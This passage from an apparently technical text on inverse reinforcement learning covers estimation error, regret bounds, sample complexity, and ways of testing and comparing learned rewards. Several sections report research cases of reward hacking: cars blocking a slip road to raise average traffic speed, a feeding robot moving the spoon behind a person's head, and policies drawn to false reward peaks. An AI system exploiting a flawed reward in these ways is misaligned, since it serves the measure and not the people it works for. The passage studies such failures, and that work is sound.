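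Adding candidates does not answer the more basic objection in *The Specification Trap* (2025), which argues, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that some human values have no common measure. If so, a person may have no exchange rate between them, and therefore no true θ to find. The machine would still settle on one, because it assumes that the person has a reward function. The paper nevertheless credits assistance games with handling uncertainty better than other approaches and with producing machines that defer to correction. But the value of that deference depends on the machine staying uncertain, and a machine with the wrong set of candidates can become certain of a reward that the person does not have.

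## Estimation error and how it grows when a policy is planned

If the candidate reward functions don't include the true one, the learned reward will stay wrong no matter how many transitions are observed. Other errors come from having too little data, and these shrink as more transitions are observed. Small errors of either kind can lead to a poor policy, because a planner adds up many slightly wrong rewards and chooses the policy with the highest total.

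### Four sources of error

| Source | Example in the corridor | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few demonstrations | the agent goes right from cell 2 with probability 0.82, but did so on all five recorded visits | yes, more demonstrations |
| Misestimated dynamics | a step right from cell 3 succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but the observer's estimate is 85 | yes, more transitions from any source |
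| Wrong model of the demonstrator | the agent ignores its own future mistakes, but the observer assumes that it allows for them | no |
| Reward class that excludes the truth | the agent dislikes pressing "left", but the observer considers only rewards that depend on the cell | no |

Data on the dynamics are often easy to collect, because the learner can try actions itself. A wrong model of the demonstrator is harder to deal with because, as Skalse and Abate argue, every model of a person will in practice contain some error.

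Kim and colleagues prove that such an error can persist even with excellent data. They construct records in which some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost exactly like the best policy, yet a maximum-entropy estimator still learns a reward under which the best policy falls short of optimal by at least a fixed amount. They prove the same for an estimator that ranks the demonstrators.

An observer who excludes the true reward from consideration can reach extreme conclusions. Suppose a noisy person with σ = 1 chooses which of two coins to toss. Coin A lands heads 51 per cent of the time and coin B 50 per cent. The person does not care how the coin lands, but likes coin A's design, which makes tossing it worth 1 more to them. They therefore choose it with probability 0.73. An observer who considers only rewards for heads and tails can explain this preference only by the one-point difference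 in the chance of heads, and so concludes that heads is worth 100 more than tails. Observing more choices makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it.

### From reward error to regret

Suppose the learned reward r̂ is within ε of the true reward r for every state and action. Write V_r(π) for the expected return of policy π under r. Changing the reward of each step by at most ε changes the return of any policy by at most

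ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

Let π* be the best policy for r, and π̂ the best policy for r̂. The regret is then

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) = [V_r(π*) − V_r̂(π*)] + [V_r̂(π*) − V_r̂(π̂)] + [V_r̂(π̂) − V_r(π̂)].

Each outer bracket is the difference between one policy's returns under the two rewards, so it is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is at most zero, because π̂ is the best policy for r̂. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

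With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2, compared with a maximum return of 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. An agent can lose the full 2. Suppose it can settle in a room that earns 0.51 per step or one that earns 0.49, and the learned reward is 0.50 for both. It may then choose the worse room and lose 0.02 per step, which adds up to 2 after discounting.

A regret of 2 is small if good policies have returns close to 100, but returns are much lower in many tasks. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing a job, after which the episode ends. If the learned reward wrongly gives 0.01 for every step of waiting, waiting forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Finishing the job in ten steps is worth only 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, so the robot waits and receives no true reward.

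The bound can also be far larger than the actual regret. With the wrong model of the demonstrator, the observer in the corridor learned rewards of 0, 0.19, 0.22, 0.25 and 1.08, when the true rewards were 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.125 from every learned reward, which doesn't affect the planned policy, reduces the largest error to 0.125. With γ = 0.9 the bound on regret is then 2.5, but the agent still goes to cell 4 and its regret is zero.

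Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a sharper inequality for episodes of fixed length. The discounted version is

regret ≤ Σ [n*(s, a) − n̂(s, a)] × [r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)], summed over states and actions,

where n* and n̂ are the expected discounted numbers of times that π* and π̂ take action a in state s. An error matters only where the two policies differ in how often they go. In the corridor they never differ, so the sum is zero.

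### Measuring error when many rewards fit

These bounds compare a learned reward with the true one, but even unlimited data usually leave many feasible rewards. An algorithm that returns a feasible reward other than the true one has not made an estimation error. Theorists therefore compare R̂, the set of feasible rewards that the observer computes from estimates of the dynamics and the policy, with R, the set that exact knowledge of both would give.

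In the corridor where a step right from cell 3 succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an observer might know every reward except x, the reward of cell 3. By the same calculation as for the door in the cooperative game, every x from −9 × 0.8 = −7.2 to 1 is consistent with an agent that always goes right. If the observer estimates the success rate at 85 per cent, they will accept every x from −7.65 to 1.

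The usual measure of the gap is the Hausdorff distance. For each reward in one set, find the distance to the nearest reward in the other set, and take the largest of these distances in either direction:

D(R, R̂) = max { max over r in R of d(r, R̂), max over r̂ in R̂ of d(r̂, R) }.

Here d(r, R̂) is the distance from r to the nearest member of R̂. Lindner and colleagues compare the two directions to recall and precision. In the corridor, every truly feasible x is also in the estimated set, so recall is perfect. But −7.65 is 0.45 from the nearest truly feasible value, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.45.

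Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, trace this distance to its causes. They write every feasible reward as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a), summed over s′,

where ζ is a penalty that is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and at least zero for all others. Keeping V and replacing the true dynamics T with the estimate T̂ changes the reward by γ |Σ (T − T̂) V(s′)|. At x = −7.2, cell 3 has value 0 and cell 4 has value 10, so the change is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, as before. The reward also changes by up to ζ wherever the observer wrongly believes that the demonstrator takes an action. If the demonstrator is deterministic, one observation in each state removes this part of the error.

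Small errors in the dynamics therefore cause small errors in the set, but only if the observer allows rewards of every form. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample equivalent to a choice between two coins. Suppose the person is now exactly optimal, receives 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and chooses coin A because it lands heads slightly more than half the time. If the observer estimates that coin A lands heads slightly less than half the time, and allows only rewards that depend on the outcome alone, the observer concludes that the person prefers tails or is indifferent. The nearest reward that the observer accepts is 0 for both outcomes, a distance of 1 from the truth, however small the estimation error.

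If the reward could also depend on the coin, the observer could attribute the choice to a slight preference for A, and the two sets would stay close. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can thus make the reward identifiable but fragile. Another common restriction, that the demonstrated action must beat the others by a fixed margin, can leave the observer with no feasible reward.

### How much data IRL needs

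The formula of Metelli and colleagues (2021) also shows how many samples are enough. Suppose a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state, the demonstrator reveals its action there, and rewards are at most 1. State values can then be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so after n tries the error in γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) is about γ/((1 − γ)√n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Planning in an environment with discount factor γ′ can multiply this error by 1/(1 − γ′). To bring the resulting error in the optimal Q-values down to ε, the learner needs about

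n = γ² / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²)

tries of every action in every state.

This agrees with the rate that they prove. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, extend the theory to learners without a simulator, including those that have only a fixed record. The main results, without constants and most logarithms, are:

| Result | Source of the data | What has error at most ε | Amount of data |
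|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues (2021) | simulator | optimal Q-values | SAγ²/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²) samples |
| Lindner and colleagues | the learner's own exploration | Q-values of the planned policy | H⁵SA/ε² samples |
| Metelli and colleagues (2023) | simulator | every reward in the feasible set | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² samples |
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed record | stored episodes | values under one chosen policy | H⁴SC log N/ε² episodes |
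| Zhao and colleagues, exploration | the learner's own exploration | values under every policy | H⁴SA log N/ε² episodes |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, which appear in the rate because each action in each state needs its own samples. The factor 1/ε² means that halving the error takes four times as much data. H is the number of steps in an episode and has the same role as 1/(1 − γ). Four of the factors in H⁵ appear because values can be as large as H and planning adds up errors over H steps, giving a product of H², which is then squared. The fifth appears because the reward may differ from step to step.

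The H³ rate has a lower power of H partly because its ε is the error in the reward itself, before any planning. Its δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The extra factor of S arises because covering the whole feasible set requires the learner to estimate the full distribution of next states, whereas a single reward only requires an average value over them. Metelli and colleagues (2023) prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

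In Zhao and colleagues' rates, C measures how well the record covers the states and actions of the policy under evaluation, and equals 1 if that policy produced the record. N measures the variety of candidate rewards. N is at most the number of candidates if that number is finite, and log N is about S if every possible reward is a candidate.

Whether IRL is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning depends on which of these guarantees the user needs. Metelli and colleagues (2021) compared their rate with the best possible rate for reinforcement learning with a simulator, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). When γ′ = γ, their rate has a fourth power in place of the third. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this means 98 million samples per state and action for IRL, compared with 1 million for reinforcement learning. They could not tell whether IRL needs the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). The usual way to remove this factor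 relies on estimating how much V varies across next states, and in IRL V is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. Apart from log N, their rate for a fixed record resembles the one for reinforcement learning from stored data. Choosing from a short list of rewards therefore takes little extra data, but estimating the whole feasible set may take up to S times as much. Their lower bounds confirm the extra factor of S when there are at least as many actions as states, though the upper and lower bounds still differ in their powers of H. They also criticise the measure that Lindner and colleagues use to compare estimated problems, because it can be zero for two problems whose feasible sets are 1 apart under Zhao and colleagues' measure.

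The lack of a simulator can matter a great deal in practice, even where the worst-case rates are the same. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, explores where new data should most reduce the uncertainty about policies that could still be the best. They tested it in a simulated environment with four paths, only one of which led to a reward, and counted the samples each method needed to bring regret below 40 per cent of the worst possible:

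| Method | Simulator | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | yes | 1,900 |
| AceIRL | no | 10,780 |
| Random exploration | no | 17,840 |
| Simplified AceIRL, which goes wherever current uncertainty is greatest | no | 24,180 |

These are averages over 50 runs. In three smaller environments, AceIRL was at best slightly better than random exploration.

All of these rates except the dependence on log N depend on the number of individual states, which makes them impractical for camera images. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, point out that no earlier algorithm for estimating the feasible set scales to large state spaces, and study environments with a linear structure. For rewards that must work under new dynamics, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,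 prove a rate that does not depend on how many different dynamics are available for demonstrations.

### Planning with deliberately low estimates

The 2ε/(1 − γ) bound requires the learned reward to be accurate everywhere, which a fixed record can rarely ensure. Zhao and colleagues weaken this requirement by subtracting from each estimated reward a penalty at least as large as its likely error. The penalty is large for actions that are rare in the record. With high probability, r̂ is then at most r everywhere, and

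V_r(π̂) ≥ V_r̂(π̂) ≥ V_r̂(π*) ≥ V_r(π*) − ε,

where ε is now the error in the return of π* alone. The first step holds because r̂ is never too high, and the second because π̂ is the best policy for r̂. The regret is at most ε, and the learned reward has to be accurate only where the best policy goes. Elsewhere it can be far too low without harm, whereas a single reward that is too high could attract the planner to a place the record barely covers.

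The guarantee holds for each feasible reward separately. If the true reward corresponds to one choice of V and ζ, the estimate built from the same V and ζ leads to a good policy. The method does not identify that choice, so the user needs another basis for choosing among the feasible rewards.

### GenPQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) narrows the choice to one reward by assuming a maximum-entropy demonstrator and some prior knowledge about the reward. Its method, Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward (GenPQR), uses recorded states, actions and next states. In each state s, the user must know one weighted average of the rewards:

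Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), summed over the actions a.

Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor action that economists use. The user can also fix the average over all actions, which helps when no single action has a known reward. With σ = 1, the method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and let u(s, a) be the logarithm of the predicted probability.
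2. Find the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Σ μ(b | s′) Q(s′, b), summed over next states s′ and actions b.
3. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(b | s) Q(s, b) + g(s).

The classifier alone gives the trivial estimator, and the other two steps find the shaping that agrees with the known averages. To solve the equation, the program starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a regression to the results, and repeats. It uses the recorded next states, so it needs no separate model of the dynamics.

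Suppose a serialised story has two chapters. In each, a reader can stop, which earns 0 and ends the process, or read the chapter. Ninety per cent read chapter 1, and 80 per cent of those who get to chapter 2 read it. With γ = 0.9 and stopping as the anchor, the method gives:

| Chapter | Q of reading | Q of stopping | Reward for reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 0.9 + 0.9 × log 0.2 = −1.55 | log 0.1 = −2.30 | 0.75 |
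| 2 | log 0.8 = −0.22 | log 0.2 = −1.61 | 1.39 |

More people read chapter 1, but its reward is lower, because part of its appeal is the chance to go on to chapter 2.

If the classifier wrongly put the share reading chapter 2 at 90 per cent, that chapter's reward would rise from 1.39 to 2.20. The reward for chapter 1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.12, although the classifier made no mistake about it. In a longer process, such errors carry back through many steps. The general bound on the error in the reward is

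√C₁ × [error in Q + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × error in u].

"Error in Q" means the error the regressions add, given the classifier's output. C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a | s) to the demonstrator's probability of the same action. If the demonstrator takes the anchor action one time in ten, C₁ is 10. C₂ measures how well the record covers the states and actions that matter for the equation, and is 1 in the best case. With γ = 0.99 and C₂ = 1, the factor in front of the classifier's error is 100.

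Both errors typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded transitions. However, part of the regression error remains if the type of regression model used cannot represent the functions it has to fit. The classifier also contributes more error when some actions are rare, because a small error in a small probability is a large error in its logarithm.

The bound applies to an average over the demonstrator's record, so the reward can still be badly wrong in states that the demonstrator seldom visits. This average bound therefore does not supply the ε needed for the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound. A wrong model of the demonstrator also would not show up as a poor fit, because the maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability.

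The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of its answer only from transitions in which the demonstrator took the anchor action. Both started from the same policy estimate, which came from AIRL. The table shows the mean squared error of the reward over 100 runs:

| Recorded trajectories | Anchor action | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | rare | 2.60 | 0.91 |
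| 1,000 | rare | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | common | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage was largest where DeepPQR had the fewest anchor transitions. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor's true reward was zero, as both methods assumed, so these tests measure estimation error and not the harm from assuming the wrong anchor reward.

### The cost of missing actions

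All the IRL rates above assume that the learner sees which actions the demonstrator takes. If the demonstration records only states and the dynamics are unknown, the learner has to find out by trial and error which actions produce the observed changes. Suppose a machine has ten buttons, and only one sequence of 20 presses opens it. A demonstration with recorded actions shows the learner that sequence. A state-only demonstration shows what the machine should look like after each press, so the learner can find the presses one at a time, with at most 9 × 20 = 180 failed attempts. If the learner could see only whether the machine opened, it might have to try 10²⁰ sequences.

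*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) proves that efficient learning from states is also possible in large environments. Its algorithm, FAIL, learns a separate policy for each time step by making the learner's observations resemble the expert's. It measures the resemblance by finding, over a set of test functions, the largest difference between a function's average on the learner's observations and its average on the expert's. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the relevant parameters and does not depend on the number of distinct observations, which is important for video because almost every frame is new. The guarantee covers finding a policy that performs nearly as well as the best one, but not recovering a reward.

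Even an observer who knows the dynamics needs more data when actions are not recorded. Suppose pressing "right" moves an agent right 55 per cent of the time, and pressing "left" moves it right 45 per cent of the time. If the agent presses "right" with probability q, it moves right with probability 0.45 + 0.1q. An observer who sees only the movements must estimate q from how often the agent moves right, and any error in that frequency becomes ten times as large in the estimate of q. For q = 0.8, matching the precision of a record with actions takes about 156 times as many observations. This multiple grows with the inverse square of the difference between the actions' effects, and becomes infinite when the effects are identical.

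Errors in the estimated dynamics now also distort the estimated policy. If the observer believes the two success rates are 56 and 46 per cent, an agent with q = 0.8 will seem to have q = 0.7. Under the maximum-entropy model with σ = 1, the inferred difference between the two buttons' Q-values falls from 1.39 to 0.85. More demonstrations would not correct this error, because it comes entirely from the observer's estimate of what the buttons do.

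## Testing a learned reward by training new policies on it

A learned reward can be accurate on average and still produce a bad policy, because the policy may visit some states far more often than the data did. Suppose one state makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and the learned reward overestimates it by 10, while every other estimate is exact. The average error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. But if a policy can stay in that state, the learned reward overestimates its return by 10 per step, or 1,000 in total with γ = 0.99. The best possible true return is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. An average error of 0.01 therefore doesn't limit the regret to 2, as an error of at most 0.01 in every state would.

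Relearning trains a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward, which directly tests for errors in that reward. Many studies report only the return of the policy trained alongside the reward. This is an easier test because the reward only has to be accurate for the states that policy visits during their joint training.

### When new policies fail

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied rewards learned from preference comparisons, not from transitions alone. A program that knew the true reward stood in for a person and compared pairs of short clips. It preferred clip B to clip A with probability

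exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r(A) and r(B) are the clips' total true rewards. Their algorithm fits a reward to the comparisons, trains a policy on it, records new clips of that policy, and repeats.

One experiment in HalfCheetah varied the total training of the original policy, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. Each setting had 50 relearning runs, with five new policies trained on each of ten learned rewards. Training the original policy for longer raised its return but lowered the returns of the new policies.

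They suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about bad running or how to improve it. A new policy starts out running badly, where the reward is least reliable. This is a hypothesis, and the effect did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid world.

The problem was clearer in a larger grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of the rooms. The original policies seldom entered the other room, so the data hardly constrained the reward there. The neural network sometimes assigned a cell in that room a higher reward than any the agent had actually earned. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

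When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as its original. If one model wrongly gives a cell a reward of 10 and the other four give it 0, the average is 2. But averaging cannot remove an error that all five models share, and McKinney and colleagues caution that it may not help in larger tasks.

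Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in the same way. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, tested AIRL in a maze where the agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. The policies trained alongside two AIRL rewards did about as well, at −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. But f-IRL's rewards passed this test on four running tasks.

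### Rewards that track the wrong feature

Reward models trained on the same data can share an error if two features nearly always occur together in that data and only one of them matters. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In the training data, the spoon usually approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

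They used 52,326 comparisons per task, and the learned rewards predicted the preferred attempt in new comparisons very well. The policies trained on those rewards did badly:

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the true reward | Success with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

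A new policy can also fail because its training went wrong. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by using the learned reward to score both the policies trained on it and those trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the arm trained on the learned reward spun round instead of reaching, yet it scored 45.0, while the arm trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. Training had therefore succeeded in maximising the learned reward, so the failure came from the reward itself.

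A learned reward can depend on spurious features even when it is trained on the true reward of every recorded transition. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network on the true rewards from a grid world where the goal is in one of two corners. The agent earns 1 when it moves onto the goal, which hides the goal from view. The network learned to predict a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible. Michaud et al. confirmed this by editing the images. When they deleted the goal, the predicted reward was close to 1 although the agent had not reached the goal. When they added a second goal, the predicted reward for reaching the first was close to 0.

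New policies trained on this reward nevertheless did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a world with two goals. In that world the learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, which still favoured reaching a goal, so training new policies would not have exposed the mistake. Michaud and colleagues point out that the mistake would matter if the world contained an object that removed all the goals. The agent would go straight to that object and earn no true reward.

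A similar shortcut appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball's position instead.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written and learn only a correction:

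r̂(s, a, s′) = written reward + g(s, a, s′).

In one simulation, the written reward was the average speed of traffic on a motorway. The self-driving cars maximised it by blocking a slip road so that no other cars could join.

Each round of the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. The method then fits the correction g to the resulting preferences, with two penalties. One discourages changing the rewards of attempts that the written reward already ranked correctly. The other applies to wrongly ranked pairs and discourages changing the reward of the better attempt, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. The preferences again came from a program that had access to the true reward.

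The method needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then repeated McKinney and colleagues' test on the traffic task, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns. New policies were close to optimal on all three, averaged over three runs each. When they trained policies for much longer than during the repair, the lockdown policies improved, but the insulin policies eventually got worse. They therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but the insulin reward probably still contained errors that a short training run had not exposed.

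### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a new policy on a learned reward is slow, and a good result only shows that the reward works in the environment where it was tested. Suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward correctly goes to A, but if A is closed, it goes to C instead of B. Gleave and colleagues use this example to argue for comparing the learned reward directly with the true one.

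Their distance, called EPIC, first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. The added terms cancel potential shaping. In the corridor, with all states and actions equally likely, C is 0.72 for every step that ends in cell 4 and −0.18 for every other step. The true reward and the version shaped by Φ(s) = s both give these values. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the standard forms of the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones, and does not depend on the rewards' scale.

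Gleave and colleagues prove that, under any dynamics, the regret is at most

16K ‖r‖ D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖r‖ the size of the true reward. K is the largest ratio between how often the best policy for either reward makes a transition at a given time and how often that transition occurs in the chosen set. If the set covers all 50 combinations of state, action and next state in the corridor equally, K can be 50, and the factor in front of ‖r‖D is 8,000. Only a tiny distance then guarantees anything.

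K becomes enormous if a good policy for the learned reward goes somewhere that the set hardly covers. To show this, they built a "mirage" reward for the maze, identical to the true reward except for a false peak in a rarely visited place. The table gives EPIC distances for transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two, along with the return of a new policy:

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | New policy's return |
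|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, reward on states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On expert transitions, the mirage reward looks perfect, but a policy trained on it does worse than AIRL's. Transitions from a mixture of the expert and random policies reveal the problem, because the expert gets past the wall and the random policy then leaves the direct route.

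EPIC also needs the reward of impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 4, because it draws S and S′ independently. A learned reward has never been fitted to such jumps. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the independent draws with next states from a model of the dynamics. Their distance, DARD, cancels potential shaping too, and mostly avoids impossible transitions. (For a step from cell 2 to cell 3, it still uses a jump from cell 1 to cell 4.) On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, with transitions from a random policy, they found:

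| Reward | EPIC | DARD | New policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for possible steps, noise for impossible ones | 0.53 | 0.00 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

EPIC puts the worst of these rewards closest to the true one, while DARD ranks the two learned rewards correctly. But DARD has no bound on regret, and Wulfe and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to noise when neighbouring steps have nearly equal rewards. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same.

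EPIC distance can also be misleadingly small when chance affects the reward more than the agent does. Suppose a fair coin adds or subtracts 100 at every step, regardless of the agent's action, while pressing one button adds 1 and pressing the other subtracts 1. A learned reward that gets the coin right but swaps the buttons leads to the worst possible policy. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward is only 0.01, because the correlation depends almost entirely on the coin. The regret bound still holds, but ‖r‖ is about 100, far more than the agent's choice of button can add or subtract in a step.

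Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid this. One member of the family uses the standard form

c(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where the average is over the next states that action a leads to, and V is the value of some fixed policy, such as tossing a coin. So c measures how much better an action is than following that policy. In the corridor, going right scores 0.09, 0.30, 0.58, 0.99 and 0.62 in cells 0 to 4, and going left scores the negatives of these. The program divides c by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. With the swapped buttons, the coin's contribution cancels and the two rewards come out as exact opposites.

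STARC distances cancel potential shaping, positive scaling, and any change that moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. The distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is bounded above and below by constant multiples of the distance. They also prove that EPIC has neither bound and that DARD lacks the lower bound in some environments. The constants depend on the environment, and the proofs cover only finite numbers of states and actions.

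Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Estimates from samples are less reliable. For the simulated arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 instead of the correct 0, and the distance to the negated reward was 1.71 instead of 2. The absolute values therefore meant little, but the estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

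Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing V can take about as much work as training a policy, and these distances are meant to avoid that training. They also criticise EPIC and DARD for needing rewards for most transitions. A grid with 100 cells has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. They propose another distance for sparse records, which contain few of the possible combinations.

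All of these distances compare the learned reward with another reward. Benchmarks supply the true reward, but someone learning a real person's preferences does not have it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and placing more trust in those that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the data share a flaw, since several methods could learn the signed distance to the mouth from the same feeding attempts.

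## Using a learned reward when the environment's dynamics change

Suppose someone swaps the corridor's two controls, so that the button marked "right" now moves the agent left. An agent that plans again for the true reward still walks to cell 4. But many methods store the reward by state and action, and may have learned the version shaped by Φ(s) = s. Under that reward, pressing "right" in cell 0 gives 0.9, because the button used to lead to cell 1. After the swap, the button pushes the agent against the left wall but still gives 0.9 at every step. No other cell gives as much, so the agent stays in cell 0. Its return is 9 under the learned reward but zero under the true one, where it could have achieved 6.561.

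If the shaped reward depended on the actual next state instead, pressing against the left wall would earn 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the agent would go to cell 4.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A reward that depends only on the state cannot favour an action in itself, such as pressing a particular button. Fu and colleagues, who developed AIRL, prove that a learned reward of this kind can have the same optimal policy as the true reward under any dynamics. Their theorem requires that the true reward also depends only on the state and that the training environment is decomposable, which means that chains of linked states connect all of it, as in the test that Cao and colleagues give for deterministic dynamics. If the learned reward then reproduces the demonstrator's policy in training, it equals the true reward plus a constant, so the two have the same optimal policy.

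The proof starts from two rewards, r and r′, that give a maximum-entropy agent the same policy. Their Q-functions can differ only by some f(s) that does not depend on the action. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) f(s′) − f(s), summed over s′.

Neither reward depends on the action, so the sum must be the same for every action. In a deterministic environment the sum is f at the next state, so f has the same value in every state that can immediately follow s. The chains extend this equality to every state in the environment, so f is constant and the two rewards differ by a constant.

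With random dynamics, the sum is an average, and f can vary even when the averages are equal. Suppose each button in the corridor moves the agent left or right with equal probability. The chains still connect all five cells, but a maximum-entropy agent presses both buttons equally often whatever its reward. A state-only reward for being in cell 0 would therefore reproduce the policy perfectly. In this case, the theorem also requires Cao and colleagues' condition for random dynamics, that the actions in each state differ enough in their effects.

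Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that only a reward that depends solely on state can work under all dynamics. For example, a learned reward that depends on both state and action can fail if new dynamics make every action in a state lead to the same next state. An agent with the true reward would have no preference among the actions, but a learned reward that was higher for one action would make the agent prefer it. Shaping that depends on the actual next state is an exception to the converse, because it doesn't change which behavior is optimal under any dynamics.

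Fu and colleagues learned rewards in small random environments and then replaced the dynamics. The reward that depended only on states still led to the best policy, while one that depended on both states and actions did little better than acting at random.

### The disabled ant

Fu and colleagues then tried a harder change. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that was running forwards, and then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled on the two hind legs, which is quite unlike the original sideways run. Ni and colleagues later repeated the test with f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL:

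| Method | Data from the demonstrator | Return on the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's original policy | states and actions | −58.8 |
| AIRL, new policy on the state-only reward | states and actions | 130.3 |
| f-IRL, new policy | states | 141.1 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, new policy | states | 145.5 |
| New policy on the true reward | none | 315.5 |

(Ni and colleagues print −29.9 for GAIL, but in Fu and colleagues' results that figure belongs to a maze.)

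The learned rewards were clearly more useful than the copied policy, which did not move the ant forwards. However, the policies trained on them earned less than half of what training on the true reward achieved. Some of this shortfall may come from how the policies were trained and not from the learned rewards. The small differences between the three learned rewards mean little, because the two groups used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

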